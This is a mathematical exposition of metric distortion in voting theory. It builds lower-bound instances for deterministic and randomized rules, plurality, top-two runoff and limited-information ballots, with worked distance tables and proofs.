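# Lower-bound constructions for the distortion of voting rules

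## Distortion, and what a lower-bound proof must show

A ranked ballot lists candidates in order of preference. It shows that a voter prefers Ann to Bob, but not by how much. A voting rule chooses a winner using only these ballots, so it can elect a candidate who is much worse for the voters than another candidate. The *distortion* of a rule is the largest possible value, across all elections, of the winner's cost to the voters divided by the best candidate's cost. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the term in 2006 for voters who assign a numerical utility to each candidate, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) recount in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey of the field's first fifteen years.

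Finding a rule's exact distortion takes two proofs. An upper-bound proof shows that the ratio never exceeds some number. A lower-bound proof shows that the ratio can be at least some number, by constructing an election in which the rule chooses badly and calculating the ratio there.

### Ballots, distances and costs

*Approximating Optimal Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) replaced utilities with distances. Voters and candidates are points in one space, and the distance d(v,c) from voter v to candidate c is v's cost if c wins. For example, it might be the number of issues on which the two disagree. Distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the direct way from one point to another is never longer than the way through a third, but the space need not be a line or a plane. A voter and a candidate may share a point, at distance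 0, as *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) explicitly allows. An assignment of distances that meets these conditions is a *metric* (strictly a pseudo-metric, if different points may lie at distance 0).

Let there be n voters and m candidates. The *social cost* SC(c) of a candidate is the sum of the distances from all voters to c. MathWorld's *Metric Voting Distortion* uses the average instead, which divides every cost by n and leaves the ratios alone. The *profile* is the list of all voters' rankings, and a metric is *consistent* with it if no voter ranks a farther candidate above a nearer one. For a deterministic rule f, one that names a single winner f(P) for each profile P without using chance, the definition reads:

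distortion(f) = sup over all profiles P and all metrics d consistent with P of SC(f(P), d) / min over c of SC(c, d)

Here "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. Because the winner depends only on P while the costs depend on d, the rule can choose a candidate who does not have the lowest cost.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2016), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, warm up with an election of three voters and three candidates. With the candidates renamed A, B and C, it looks like this:

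| Voter | Ballot | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Social cost | | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If a rule elects A, the total cost to the voters is 6, compared with 2 for C, a ratio of 3. The rule's only input is the column of ballots, which does not distinguish the three candidates. Goel and colleagues add that no other metric consistent with the ballots gives A a higher ratio.

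### What one election can prove

An *instance* is a profile together with a consistent metric. Each instance gives one ratio, and the distortion of the rule is at least that ratio, so a single instance proves a lower bound. An upper bound has to hold for all profiles and all metrics consistent with them.

Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, describes the problem as a game against an adversary, who sees the rule's winner and then chooses any distances consistent with the ballots. For a given profile, winner W and rival X, the adversary solves a linear program that chooses the distances between voters and candidates to maximize the total distance to W, with the total distance to X fixed at 1. A computer can therefore find the worst metric for any one profile, but it cannot check all of the infinitely many profiles. For upper bounds, Kempe uses the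 dual program, where a flow through a certain network with a small enough objective value bounds W's total distance relative to X's under every metric consistent with the ballots.

A lower-bound proof does not need a single election whose ratio equals the bound, either. For Ranked Pairs, a rule built on pairwise majorities, Goel and colleagues construct one instance for each whole number t ≥ 2, with a cost of 5t + 4 for the winner and t + 4 for a better candidate. The ratio is 504/104, or about 4.85, at t = 100 and passes 4.99 at t = 1,597, but it always stays below 5. For every number below 5, some instance has a larger ratio, so no such number can be an upper bound, and the distortion is at least 5.

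The work of building an instance goes in this order:

1. Choose positions for the voters and candidates, or write down a table of distances directly.
2. Write the ballots that the positions allow. Where a voter is equally far from two candidates, the designer picks the order.
3. Run the rule on the ballots and check that it elects the intended poor candidate, W.
4. Add up the distances to W and to a better candidate, X.
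5. Divide the first sum by the second.

X does not have to be the best candidate. If another candidate has a lower social cost, the true ratio is larger than the one computed with X, so the lower bound still holds. The third step usually takes the most ingenuity, because a sensible rule tends not to elect a candidate whom most voters dislike.

### A quick test for a table of distances

Only distances between a voter and a candidate enter the social costs. A designer would like to write down those n × m numbers and forget about the space, but needs to know that some space has them. Goel and colleagues show that one inequality settles the question. For all voters v, v' and all candidates c, c':

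d(v,c) ≤ d(v,c') + d(v',c') + d(v',c)

In words, the distance from v to c is at most the length of the path from v to c' to v' to c. Every metric satisfies this inequality. The useful fact is the converse, that any table of non-negative numbers satisfying the inequality extends to a full metric. Kempe takes the inequality as the definition.

In the election above, the largest entry in the table is the distance of 3 between voter 2 and A. The path from voter 2 to A through B and voter 1 has length 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the entry satisfies the triangle inequality with equality. If the entry were 4, it would violate the inequality, and no metric space would have these distances.

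To see why passing is enough, fill in the missing distances as Goel and colleagues do. Let the distance between two candidates c and c' be the largest value of |d(v,c) − d(v,c')| over all voters v, and the distance between two voters v and v' the largest value of |d(v,c) − d(v',c)| over all candidates c. Now check the triangles:

- Take voters v and v' and a candidate c. The distance between the voters equals d(v,c') − d(v',c') for some candidate c', after swapping the voters' names if necessary. The test, with c and c' exchanged, says that this difference is at most d(v,c) + d(v',c), which is the triangle inequality for that side.
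- For another side of the same triangle, d(v,c) − d(v',c) is one of the differences over which the maximum runs. Hence d(v,c) is at most the distance between the voters plus d(v',c).
- For three candidates a, b and c, pick a voter u who attains the maximum for a and c. Split the difference d(u,a) − d(u,c) at d(u,b). Neither part can exceed the corresponding distance between candidates.

The remaining triangles, two candidates with a voter and three voters, go the same way.

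A table of distances whose entries all lie between 1 and 3 always satisfies the inequality, since the left side is at most 3 and the right side is at least 3. Any profile therefore has a consistent metric, in which each voter's distances rise from 1 to 3 down the ballot. Anshelevich and colleagues state this as a proposition. Because the distance model rules out no profile, the designer may use any ballots on which the rule performs badly.

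### One rule or every rule

To prove a lower bound for a particular rule, we can run the rule to find the winner and then construct one metric that is bad for that winner. A bound for *every* deterministic rule is harder to prove, because an unknown rule might elect any candidate. The proof therefore fixes a profile and gives a bad metric for each possible winner, all consistent with the same ballots. Whichever candidate the rule elects, the metric for that candidate gives the lower bound.

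The three-voter profile is an example. Replacing A by B, B by C and C by A throughout, and renumbering the voters to match, gives the same three ballots. Applying the same relabelling to the distances shows that if a rule elects B, there is a consistent metric in which B has social cost 6 and A has social cost 2, and if it elects C, there is one in which C has social cost 6 and B has social cost 2. Therefore no deterministic rule has distortion below 3, a bound that can also be proved with only two candidates.

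When a voting rule receives less information, the designer of a lower bound has more freedom in choosing bad instances. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) considers rules that receive only pairwise counts, the number of voters who prefer one candidate to another for each pair. For these rules, the bad instances for different winners can have different profiles, as long as their pairwise counts agree. The rule must then elect the same candidate in every instance, including the one built to make that candidate a bad choice.

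### Distance ties

Voter 1 in the example is equally far from all three candidates, so she could have submitted any ballot. The designer chose the order A, B, C because it suited the construction. The usual definition permits this choice. Anshelevich and Postl count both orders as consistent when two distances are equal. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021) also allow either order in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, and promise not to "abuse" the assumption.

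Allowing equal distances does not affect the lower bound. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) explains that it only avoids carrying infinitesimal distances through the analysis, and the four-point test gives a short proof. For a small ε > 0, we add ε to each voter's distance from their first choice, 3ε to the distance from their last, and increasing amounts in between. The left side of the test grows by at most 3ε and the right side by at least 3ε, so the table still passes. Every voter now strictly prefers the candidates in ballot order, and no social cost has risen by more than 3εn. With ε = 0.01, candidate A in the example has a social cost of 6.06 and C has 2.06, a ratio of 2.94. The ratio approaches 3 as ε approaches 0.

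On a line, the same repair means moving the tied voters slightly. In *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences*, Skowron and Elkind (2017) put one candidate at −1, another at 1, and a group of voters at −0.0001 instead of 0. Those voters are slightly closer to the candidate at −1, so they strictly prefer that candidate.

### Vote ties

A *vote tie* concerns the rule rather than the voters. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places, but in the election above A, B and C have one each, so the votes alone do not determine the winner. If ties were broken in favour of C, plurality would have no distortion here.

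One remedy is to take r copies of each of the three voters and add one more voter at the position of voter 1, with the ballot A, B, C. A then has r + 1 first places, against r for each of the others, and wins outright. The costs are 6r + 1 for A and 2r + 1 for C, so the ratio is 61/21, about 2.90, for r = 10 and 601/201, about 2.99, for r = 100. The extra voter decides the election but hardly affects the costs. Anshelevich and colleagues also use an extra voter in their examples for plurality and for the Borda rule (a rule that gives points by rank), where a voter at the central point makes the poor candidate the unique winner.

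A voter who is equally far from all candidates may cast any ballot. We can always add such a voter, because the new point passes the four-point test if its distance from the candidates is at least half the greatest distance between two candidates.

Rules with several rounds offer more occasions for a tie. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which much of the literature calls single transferable vote or STV, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places among those still in the race. Skowron and Elkind adopt the *parallel-universe* convention of Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia: a candidate counts as a winner if some sequence of choices at the tied eliminations leaves that candidate standing. They illustrate it with eight voters and candidates c1 to c4, whose first places number 3, 2, 2 and 1:

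- c4 goes out first, and that ballot passes to c1. The count is now 4, 2, 2, with c2 and c3 tied for last.
- If c3 goes out, both of its ballots pass to c2. The count is 4 to 4, and either c1 or c2 can win.
- If c2 goes out instead, c1 leads c3 by 5 to 3 and wins.

The winners are therefore c1 and c2. When a rule has several winners, its distortion is that of the worst one, both in Skowron and Elkind and in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023).

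This convention lets the designer of a lower bound resolve every tie in the most harmful way, which may seem too convenient. For IRV, the designer can avoid relying on it by copying the electorate and adding a few ballots. Suppose the desired order of elimination ends with W as the winner. The designer adds one ballot headed by the first candidate to be eliminated, two headed by the second, and so on, each with W in second place, and then m ballots headed by W. These extra ballots break each tie as the designer wants. If the original electorate appears more than m times, they are too few to overturn any count that was not tied. Their number depends only on m, so their effect on the ratio tends to zero as the number of copies grows.

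### The ceiling

How large a ratio can a designer hope for? Anshelevich and colleagues give a limit that depends on a single number. If k of the n voters prefer the winner W to the best candidate X, with k at least 1, then

SC(W) / SC(X) ≤ 1 + 2(n − k)/k

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let D be the distance between W and X. A voter who prefers W is at least as close to W as to X. The two distances add up to at least D, so this voter's distance to X is at least D/2. There are k such voters, so SC(X) ≥ kD/2.

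By the triangle inequality, a voter v who prefers X is at distance at most d(v,X) + D from W. Each of the k voters who prefer W is at distance at most d(v,X) from W. Summing over all voters gives SC(W) ≤ SC(X) + (n − k)D. The first inequality gives D ≤ 2·SC(X)/k. Substituting this into the second and dividing by SC(X) gives the upper bound SC(W)/SC(X) ≤ 1 + 2(n − k)/k.

With 100 voters, the ratio is at most 3 if 50 of them prefer W to X, 19 if 10 do, and 199 if only one does. A large ratio therefore requires ballots on which the rule elects W although nearly all voters prefer X. If at least half the voters always prefer a rule's winner to the best candidate, the rule's distortion is at most 3.

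The ratio can equal the upper bound only if every step of the proof holds with equality, which also determines where the voters must be. All the voters who prefer X must be at X, at distance D from W. All those who prefer W must be halfway between the candidates, at distance D/2 from both. *Of the People* (2017) derives this arrangement for the case where half the voters prefer each candidate. The halfway voters are indifferent but vote for W, which is why ties in distance are so common in lower-bound proofs.

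The other candidates can keep the ratio below the ceiling. In the three-voter election, only voter 1 prefers A to C, so k = 1 and the ceiling is 5, but the worst ratio for those ballots is 3. To reach 5, voters 2 and 3 would both have to stand at C. Voter 2 ranks B above C, so B would have to be at the same point. Voter 3 ranks A above B, so A would have to be there too, and the distance between A and C would be 0. A small k is therefore not enough, because the ballots must also let X's supporters stand at X while W stays far away.

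## Two candidates and a tied vote: the bound of 3 for every deterministic rule

When two candidates tie, the distortion is at most 3. Anshelevich and colleagues used the arrangement that reaches this maximum to prove that every deterministic rule has distortion at least 3. The proof needs only two voters.

Put the candidates on a line, X at 0 and W at 2. Voter 1 prefers X and voter 2 prefers W. Two placements of the voters fit these ballots:

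| | Voter 1 (ballot X, W) | Voter 2 (ballot W, X) | Cost of X | Cost of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is better | at 0 | at 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| W is better | at 1 | at 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

In each row one voter stands at a candidate, and the other is at the midpoint and does not care who wins.

A deterministic rule receives the same two ballots in both rows, so it elects the same candidate in both. If it elects W, the ratio is 3 in the row where X is better. If it elects X, the ratio is 3 in the row where W is better. The argument doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it applies to every deterministic rule. It applies even if the rule is given the candidates' positions and the fact that all voters stand on the line, since these are the same in both rows and don't show which voter cares about the result.

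The instance extends to any even number of voters by copying each of the two voters equally often. It extends to more candidates by placing the extra ones at 100 and at the bottom of every ballot. A rule that elects one of those has distortion far above 3.

These ballots cannot give a distortion above 3, because that upper bound holds whichever candidate wins. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* observes that if every pairwise contest is close to even, any rule's distortion approaches 3. A ratio above 3 requires a rule that elects a candidate who loses head-to-head against the best one.

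### The same bound without ties

When X is better, Anshelevich and colleagues remove the distance tie by placing voter 2 at distance 1 + ε from X and 1 − ε from W. The costs are then 1 + ε for X and 3 − ε for W. The ratio is 2.96 for ε = 0.01 and 2.996 for ε = 0.001.

The tie leaves no gap in the proof, since a deterministic rule must name a winner even when the votes are level. Nor is the bound limited to exact ties, which are rare in a large electorate. To see this, suppose an extra voter makes the count k for X and k + 1 for W.

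- If the rule elects W, put the k voters at X and the other k + 1 at the midpoint. X costs k + 1 and W costs 3k + 1. The ratio is 301/101, about 2.98, for k = 100 and about 2.998 for k = 1,000.
- If the rule elects X, against the majority, put the k + 1 voters at W and the k at the midpoint. W costs k and X costs 3k + 2, so the ratio is above 3.

Both changes can be made at once. With k = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, neither kind of tie occurs, and the ratio for W is still 2.994.

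If the rule follows the majority, the distortion can be near 3 only when the vote is close. When three quarters of the voters prefer the winner to the best candidate, the distortion is at most 1.67.

### Rules that attain 3

With two candidates, the distortion of majority rule never exceeds 3. With more candidates, majority preferences can form a cycle, and for five years nobody knew whether any deterministic rule could guarantee 3. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, showed that one can, using a rule called Plurality Matching. It elects a candidate W for whom each voter can be assigned a partner, possibly herself, so that every voter is used as a partner exactly once and each voter likes W at least as much as her partner's first choice. The hard part of the paper is proving that such a candidate always exists.

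Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022), in *Plurality Veto*, found a simpler rule that produces one. Each candidate starts with a point for every ballot that ranks them first, which makes n points in all. The voters then take turns in a fixed order. Each removes one point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points. The candidate who runs out last wins. Here is the rule at work on a profile from Gkatzelis and colleagues, in which A starts with two points and B and C with one each:

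| Voter | Ballot | Removes a point from | Whose first place gave that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C | voter 2 |
| 2 | C, A, B | B | voter 4 |
| 3 | A, C, B | A | voter 1 |
| 4 | B, A, C | A | voter 3 |

A wins, and the last column lists the partners. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) explains why the pairing works for any profile. The winner W still has a point before every removal, so a voter who takes a point from a candidate t likes W at least as much as t. The voter who gave that point has t as their first choice. Everyone gives one point and removes one, so everyone is a partner once.

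The bound of 3 follows from the triangle inequality. Let v be a voter, u her partner, t the first choice of u, and X any other candidate. Then

d(v,W) ≤ d(v,t) ≤ d(v,X) + d(u,X) + d(u,t) ≤ d(v,X) + 2·d(u,X)

The last step holds because u is at least as close to t as to X. Summed over all voters, the first term is SC(X) and the second is 2·SC(X), so SC(W) ≤ 3·SC(X).

Other rules have the same guarantee. Peters (2023) describes one in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*. The rule replaces each candidate with as many clones as they have first places, reverses all the ballots, and uses multi-winner STV to elect all the clones but one. Peters shows that the clone left out belongs to a candidate with distortion at most 3. Ordinary IRV has no such guarantee.

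So 3 is the best distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee, and Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, call the picture for deterministic rules "complete". A lower-bound instance for a particular deterministic rule therefore adds nothing if its ratio is 3 or less, because every such rule already has distortion at least 3. A ratio above 3 shows that the rule is worse than the best deterministic rule given the same ballots. Ranked Pairs is one example, with instances whose ratios approach 5. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* cites an earlier lower bound of 3.1128 for all deterministic rules that receive only pairwise counts, so none of them can match the best deterministic rule that receives full rankings.

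The two-candidate instance also gives a lower bound on how much voters must report. Plurality Veto needs only a first choice and one removal from each voter. Chen and colleagues prove that a deterministic procedure with distortion at most D, where D is at least 3, needs at least 2n/(D + 1) bits of communication from n voters in the worst case, even if it questions them in rounds and can stop early. A guarantee of 3 therefore requires at least n/2 bits. Suppose that the candidates are 2 units apart and 100 voters send 20 bits in all. The preferences of at least 80 voters can then remain open, and all 80 may prefer the loser. If those 80 are at the loser's location and the other 20 are at the midpoint, where a voter can have either preference, the voters' total distance is 180 to the winner and 20 to the loser, a ratio of 9.

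### If no voter is indifferent

All these instances rely on voters at or near the midpoint. To measure how much the bound depends on them, Anshelevich and Postl call a voter α-decisive, for α between 0 and 1, if her distance to her first choice is at most α times her distance to her second. Every voter is 1-decisive, and a 0-decisive voter is located exactly at her first choice.

Suppose α = 1/2 and the candidates are still 2 apart. Voter 2 can no longer stand at the midpoint, and the designer does best to put her 2/3 from W and 4/3 from X. The voters' total distance is then 4/3 to X and 2 + 2/3 = 8/3 to W, a ratio of 2. In general, the two-candidate instance gives a ratio of 1 + 2α, which falls to 1 when α = 0.

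With more candidates, the lower bound rises part of the way back. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove a bound of 2 + α − 2(1 − α)/m for even m. Their construction is easiest to follow at α = 0, where it describes a group choosing one of its own members. Let four people form two camps, {a1, a2} and {b1, b2}. Each ranks herself first, then her campmate, then the other camp. If the rule elects a1, put b1 and b2 at a single point and every other pair at distance 1. The total distance is then 3 to a1 and 2 to b1, a ratio of 1.5. With m people in two equal camps, the totals are m − 1 and m/2, and the ratio tends to 2 as m grows. Plurality Matching guarantees distortion of at most 2 + α, so no construction can improve on this bound in the limit of large m.

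### Tossing a coin

A randomized rule can achieve a distortion below 3 because it doesn't have to commit to one candidate. It outputs a lottery over the candidates, and its cost is the expected cost of the winner. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, illustrates this with the same two voters. Choosing the winner by a fair coin flip has an expected cost of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 in both rows of the first table, while the optimal cost is 1.

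No other lottery does better on this profile. Suppose the rule elects W with probability p. Its ratio is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p when X is better, and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p when W is better. The two ratios add to 4, so at least one is 2 or more. Anshelevich and Postl prove the bound this way. With α-decisive voters, the same calculation gives a bound of 1 + α.

The comparison assumes that the distances are fixed before the coin toss. It also averages over the two outcomes, and half the time the voters still get the candidate whose total distance from them is three times the other's.

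Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2021) proved in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* that randomized rules cannot guarantee a distortion of 2 once there are three candidates. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026), the best distortion that randomized rules can guarantee for elections of any size is between 2.1126 and 2.1248.

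### Median cost: a bound of 5

The number 3 also depends on adding up the distances. Anshelevich and colleagues consider an alternative in which a candidate's cost is the median of the voters' distances, and there the bound for deterministic rules rises to 5. Their proof uses three candidates and the circular ballots of the three-voter election in the previous section, with A, B and C now called W, Y and X. These distances fit the ballots and pass the four-point test:

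| Voter | Ballot | Distance to W | Distance to Y | Distance to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, Y, X | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Y, X, W | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | X, W, Y | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Median | | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | | 13 | 9 | 7 |

If the rule elects W, its median cost is 5 times that of X. As in the three-voter election, relabelling covers the other two possible winners. Replacing each voter with the same number of copies doesn't change the medians.

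By total cost, W is only 13/7, or about 1.86, times as bad as X in this table. The difference comes from voter 1, who is 5 away from everybody. Her distance makes up most of X's total but doesn't affect X's median, which would be 1 even if she were much farther away. The designer can therefore use her vote for W without raising X's median cost.

The bound of 5 is also exact, because Anshelevich and colleagues prove that Copeland, which elects the candidate with the most pairwise victories, has distortion at most 5 for median cost. For lotteries, Anshelevich and Postl prove a lower bound of 3 and give a rule with distortion at most 4.

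One can also judge candidates by a percentile other than the median. From the median up to the two-thirds point, the lower bound remains 5, and beyond that it is 3. Below the median, no deterministic rule has a finite guarantee, as the tied two-candidate election shows. Suppose the cost is the distance at the 25th percentile and the rule elects W. If half the voters are at X and half are at the midpoint between X and W, the cost is 0 for X and 1 for W.

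## Plurality: dividing the votes of the good candidates

The distortion of plurality with m candidates is exactly 2m − 1, which is 5 for three candidates and 19 for ten. The lower bound comes from an extreme case of vote splitting. Most voters divide their votes among several similar good candidates, so a poor candidate with a small but united following can win.

### The instance on a line

Suppose a poor candidate b is at −1 and m − 1 good candidates are at 1. One voter is at 0, equally far from every candidate, and ranks b first. The other m − 1 voters are at 1, and each ranks a different good candidate first. Every candidate has one first-place vote, and the tie-breaking rule picks b.

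The voter at 0 is 1 away from b and all the others are 2 away, so b has a social cost of 1 + 2(m − 1) = 2m − 1. A good candidate costs only 1, which comes from the voter at 0. With three candidates, the whole election looks like this:

| Voter | Position | Ballot | Distance to b | Distance to a1 | Distance to a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | b, a1, a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | a1, a2, b | 2 | 0 | 0 |
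| 3 | 1 | a2, a1, b | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Social cost | | | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is 5. Two of the three voters rank b last, and b would lose to either rival head-to-head, but plurality counts only first places. IRV would not elect b, because when one good candidate is eliminated, its vote passes to the other. Skowron and Elkind obtain the line instance from a family of instances that covers all scoring rules.

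We can break the tie in first-place votes by taking r copies of the electorate and adding one voter at 0 with the ballot b, a1, a2. Then b has r + 1 first-place votes and each good candidate has r, so b wins outright. The costs are r(2m − 1) + 1 for b and r + 1 for a good candidate. With three candidates, the ratio is 51/11, or about 4.64, for r = 10 and 501/101, or about 4.96, for r = 100.

The distance ties are just as easy to remove. In the three-voter election, moving voter 1 to −0.01 and both a2 and voter 3 to 1.01 makes every ballot in the table follow from strict differences in distance. The costs are then 5.00 for b and 1.02 for a1, a ratio of 4.90. The good candidates therefore need only be close together compared with their distance from b, not identical.

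The same election is even worse when measured by median cost. The median distance is 0 to a1 and 2 to b, so the ratio of b's cost to a1's is infinite. Anshelevich and colleagues use their total-cost instances in this way to show that plurality has unbounded distortion for median cost with three or more candidates.

### The winner's share of the vote

The upper bound follows from the ceiling in the first section, which depends on how many voters prefer the winner W to the best candidate X. The n voters divide their first-place votes among m candidates, so a plurality winner W gets at least n/m of them, and everyone who ranks W first prefers W to X. With n/m such voters, the ceiling is 1 + 2(m − 1) = 2m − 1, which equals the ratio in the line instance.

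Writing s for the share of voters who rank W first turns the ceiling into 2/s − 1:

| Winner's share of first places | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 40% | 4 |
| 25% | 7 |
| 10% | 19 |

If a candidate wins with 40% of the vote, their total distance to the voters is at most 4 times that of the best candidate, regardless of how many candidates run. The number of candidates matters only because, with more of them, someone can win with a smaller share of the vote.

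Sun and Zhu (2026) note in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* that these values are exact for any candidate who wins if the ballots show only first choices. The worst case is the arrangement that attains the upper bound, with all the other candidates at X.

### Adding a runoff

Many countries elect presidents by a top-two runoff, in which the two candidates with the most first-place votes meet in a second vote. This rule elects a good candidate in the line instance. If b reaches the runoff, its opponent is a good candidate, who wins by m − 1 votes to 1.

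The designer therefore needs two poor finalists. Put the m − 2 good candidates at 0 and the poor candidates b1 and b2 at −2 and 2. One voter stands at −1 and ranks b1 first, and another stands at 1 and ranks b2 first. Both are as close to the good candidates as to their favourite. The remaining m − 2 voters are at 0, each with a different good candidate in first place. For m = 5:

| Voter | Position | First choice | Choice in the runoff | Distance to b1 | Distance to each good candidate |
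|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | b1 | b1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | b2 | b2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | a1 | b1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | a2 | b1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | a3 | b1 | 2 | 0 |
| Social cost | | | | 10 | 2 |

Each of the five candidates gets one first-place vote, and the tie-breaking rule sends b1 and b2 to the runoff. Voters 3 to 5 are equally far from both and may vote either way, but the ratio stays the same because b1 and b2 both have a social cost of 10. For general m, the winner's social cost is 1 + 3 + 2(m − 2) = 2m and a good candidate's is 2, so the ratio is m.

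Taking r copies of each voter and adding one voter at −1 and one at 1 avoids the tie in the first round, so both poor candidates reach the second round. For m = 5 and r = 100, a poor candidate has cost 1,004 and a good one 202, a ratio of about 4.97.

The table of results in Anshelevich and colleagues does not include the runoff, but the triangle inequality gives a matching upper bound for three or more candidates. Let W beat V in the runoff. If V is the best candidate X, at least half the voters prefer W to X and the ratio is at most 3. Otherwise, let D be the distance from X to W and E the distance from X to V. Let p and q be the shares of voters who rank W and V first, and h the share who prefer W to V, which is at least 1/2. Then:

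- Voters who rank W first are at least D/2 from X, and no farther from W than from X.
- Voters who rank V first are at least E/2 from X.
- The other voters who prefer W to V, a share of h − p, are no farther from W than from V. They are therefore at most E farther from W than from X, and at least (D − E)/2 from X.
- Nobody is more than D farther from W than from X.

If E is at least D, these facts give an average distance to X of at least (p + q)D/2, and an average distance to W that is larger by at most (1 − p)D. The ratio is then at most 1 + 2(1 − p)/(p + q). If E is smaller than D, the ratio is at most

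1 + [(h − p)E + (1 − h)D] / [pD/2 + qE/2 + (h − p)(D − E)/2]

For fixed D, the fraction's numerator and denominator are both linear in E, so the fraction is largest at E = 0 or E = D. At E = 0 the bound is 1 + 2(1 − h)/h, which is at most 3. At E = D the bound is again 1 + 2(1 − p)/(p + q).

It remains to show that this last expression never exceeds m, or equivalently that (m + 1)p + (m − 1)q ≥ 2. The finalists have the two largest shares. If p ≥ q, then mp ≥ 1 and p + (m − 1)q ≥ 1, and adding these gives the inequality. If p < q, then q + (m − 1)p ≥ 1. We also have 2p + (m − 2)q ≥ 1, because the left side exceeds q + (m − 1)p by (m − 3)(q − p). Adding these two bounds gives the inequality again.

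The distortion of the runoff is therefore exactly m for three or more candidates, about half that of plurality. If the finalists have 25% and 20% of the first-round vote, the ratio is at most 4.33 when the leader wins the runoff and at most 4.56 when the other finalist does. A plurality winner with 25% could have a ratio of 7. The distortion of the runoff still grows with m because the good candidates can divide the first-round vote.

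### What the ballot leaves out

No deterministic rule that receives only first choices has lower distortion than plurality. In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, Kempe (2020) proves that a deterministic rule has distortion at least (2m − k)/k if it learns, in a single round, only which candidates each voter ranks in k given positions. For k = 1 this bound is 2m − 1, which is the distortion of plurality.

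Suppose that voters list their top k candidates in order. Kempe's profile has the same number of voters for every possible list. With six candidates and k = 2 there are 30 lists, so 30 voters are enough. The lists treat all candidates alike, but the rule must elect someone, say w. The adversary then chooses the distances:

- The 10 voters who list w are 1/2 away from every candidate.
- The 20 voters who do not list w are 1 away from w and 0 away from everyone else.

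The total distance is 10 × 1/2 + 20 = 25 to w and 10 × 1/2 = 5 to any other candidate, so the ratio is 5. The adversary can choose these distances because the 20 ballots without w do not show whether w comes third or last. In general, a fraction k/m of the voters list w, so the average distance is 1 − k/(2m) to w and k/(2m) to any other candidate, and the ratio is (2m − k)/k. Kempe adds tiny, unequal amounts to the distances so that no voter is indifferent. When k = 1, this is the line instance for plurality with all distances halved.

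Sun and Zhu need only m voters, one for each candidate. They number the candidates around a circle and have voter i list candidate i and the next k − 1 candidates. With six candidates and k = 2, each candidate is on two of the six ballots. With the same distances, the winner has a cost of 5 and the others have a cost of 1.

Asking for last choices instead does not help either. If the k positions include the last, Kempe puts one candidate so far away that every voter ranks that candidate last. The last position then provides no useful information, and the bound for the remaining m − 1 candidates and k − 1 positions is even higher.

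With ten candidates, the bound is 19 for one position, 9 for two, 4 for four and 3 for five. When the number of positions exceeds half the number of candidates, the two-candidate bound of 3 is stronger.

For top-two lists, Sun and Zhu found the best possible distortion for every number of candidates:

| Candidates | Best distortion with top-two lists | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 + 2√2, about 3.83 | 7 |
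| 5 | √17, about 4.12 | 9 |
| 6 or more | m − 1 | 2m − 1 |

With six or more candidates, an optimal rule is to elect a candidate with at least half of the first places if there is one, and otherwise the candidate on the most lists. The check for first places is necessary. Suppose 90 of 100 voters list c and then w, while the other 10 list w and then c. Both candidates are on every list, so without the check w could win. If the 90 voters are at c and the other 10 are halfway between c and w, electing w gives a ratio of 19. For longer lists the exact values are still open, but Kempe gives a rule with distortion at most 79m/k, so his lower bound is tight up to a constant factor.

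Voters can also send information in forms other than ranking positions. Kempe proves that if each voter sends b bits in one round, under any encoding, the distortion with m candidates is at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. With 1,002 candidates, ten bits are enough to name a first choice, and the bound is 199. The distortion of a one-round rule is unbounded unless each message identifies the voter's first choice. Suppose that all voters send the same message, and that it is compatible with two different first choices. At least one of those two candidates loses, and all the voters may be at distance 0 from that candidate. The winner can be any distance away, so the distortion is unbounded.

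Plurality Veto also needs little information from each voter, but Kempe's bound doesn't apply to it because it takes more than one round. Earlier voters' choices determine which candidates a voter can remove a point from.

### Drawing the winner by lot

Chance is another way around the bound. Return to the profile in which each of m candidates has the same number of first places. A rule that sees only first choices and draws the winner by lot must give some candidate a probability of at least 1/m. The designer makes this candidate the poor one, with cost 2m − 1 against 1 for the others. The expected cost is then at least

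(1/m)(2m − 1) + (1 − 1/m) = 3 − 2/m

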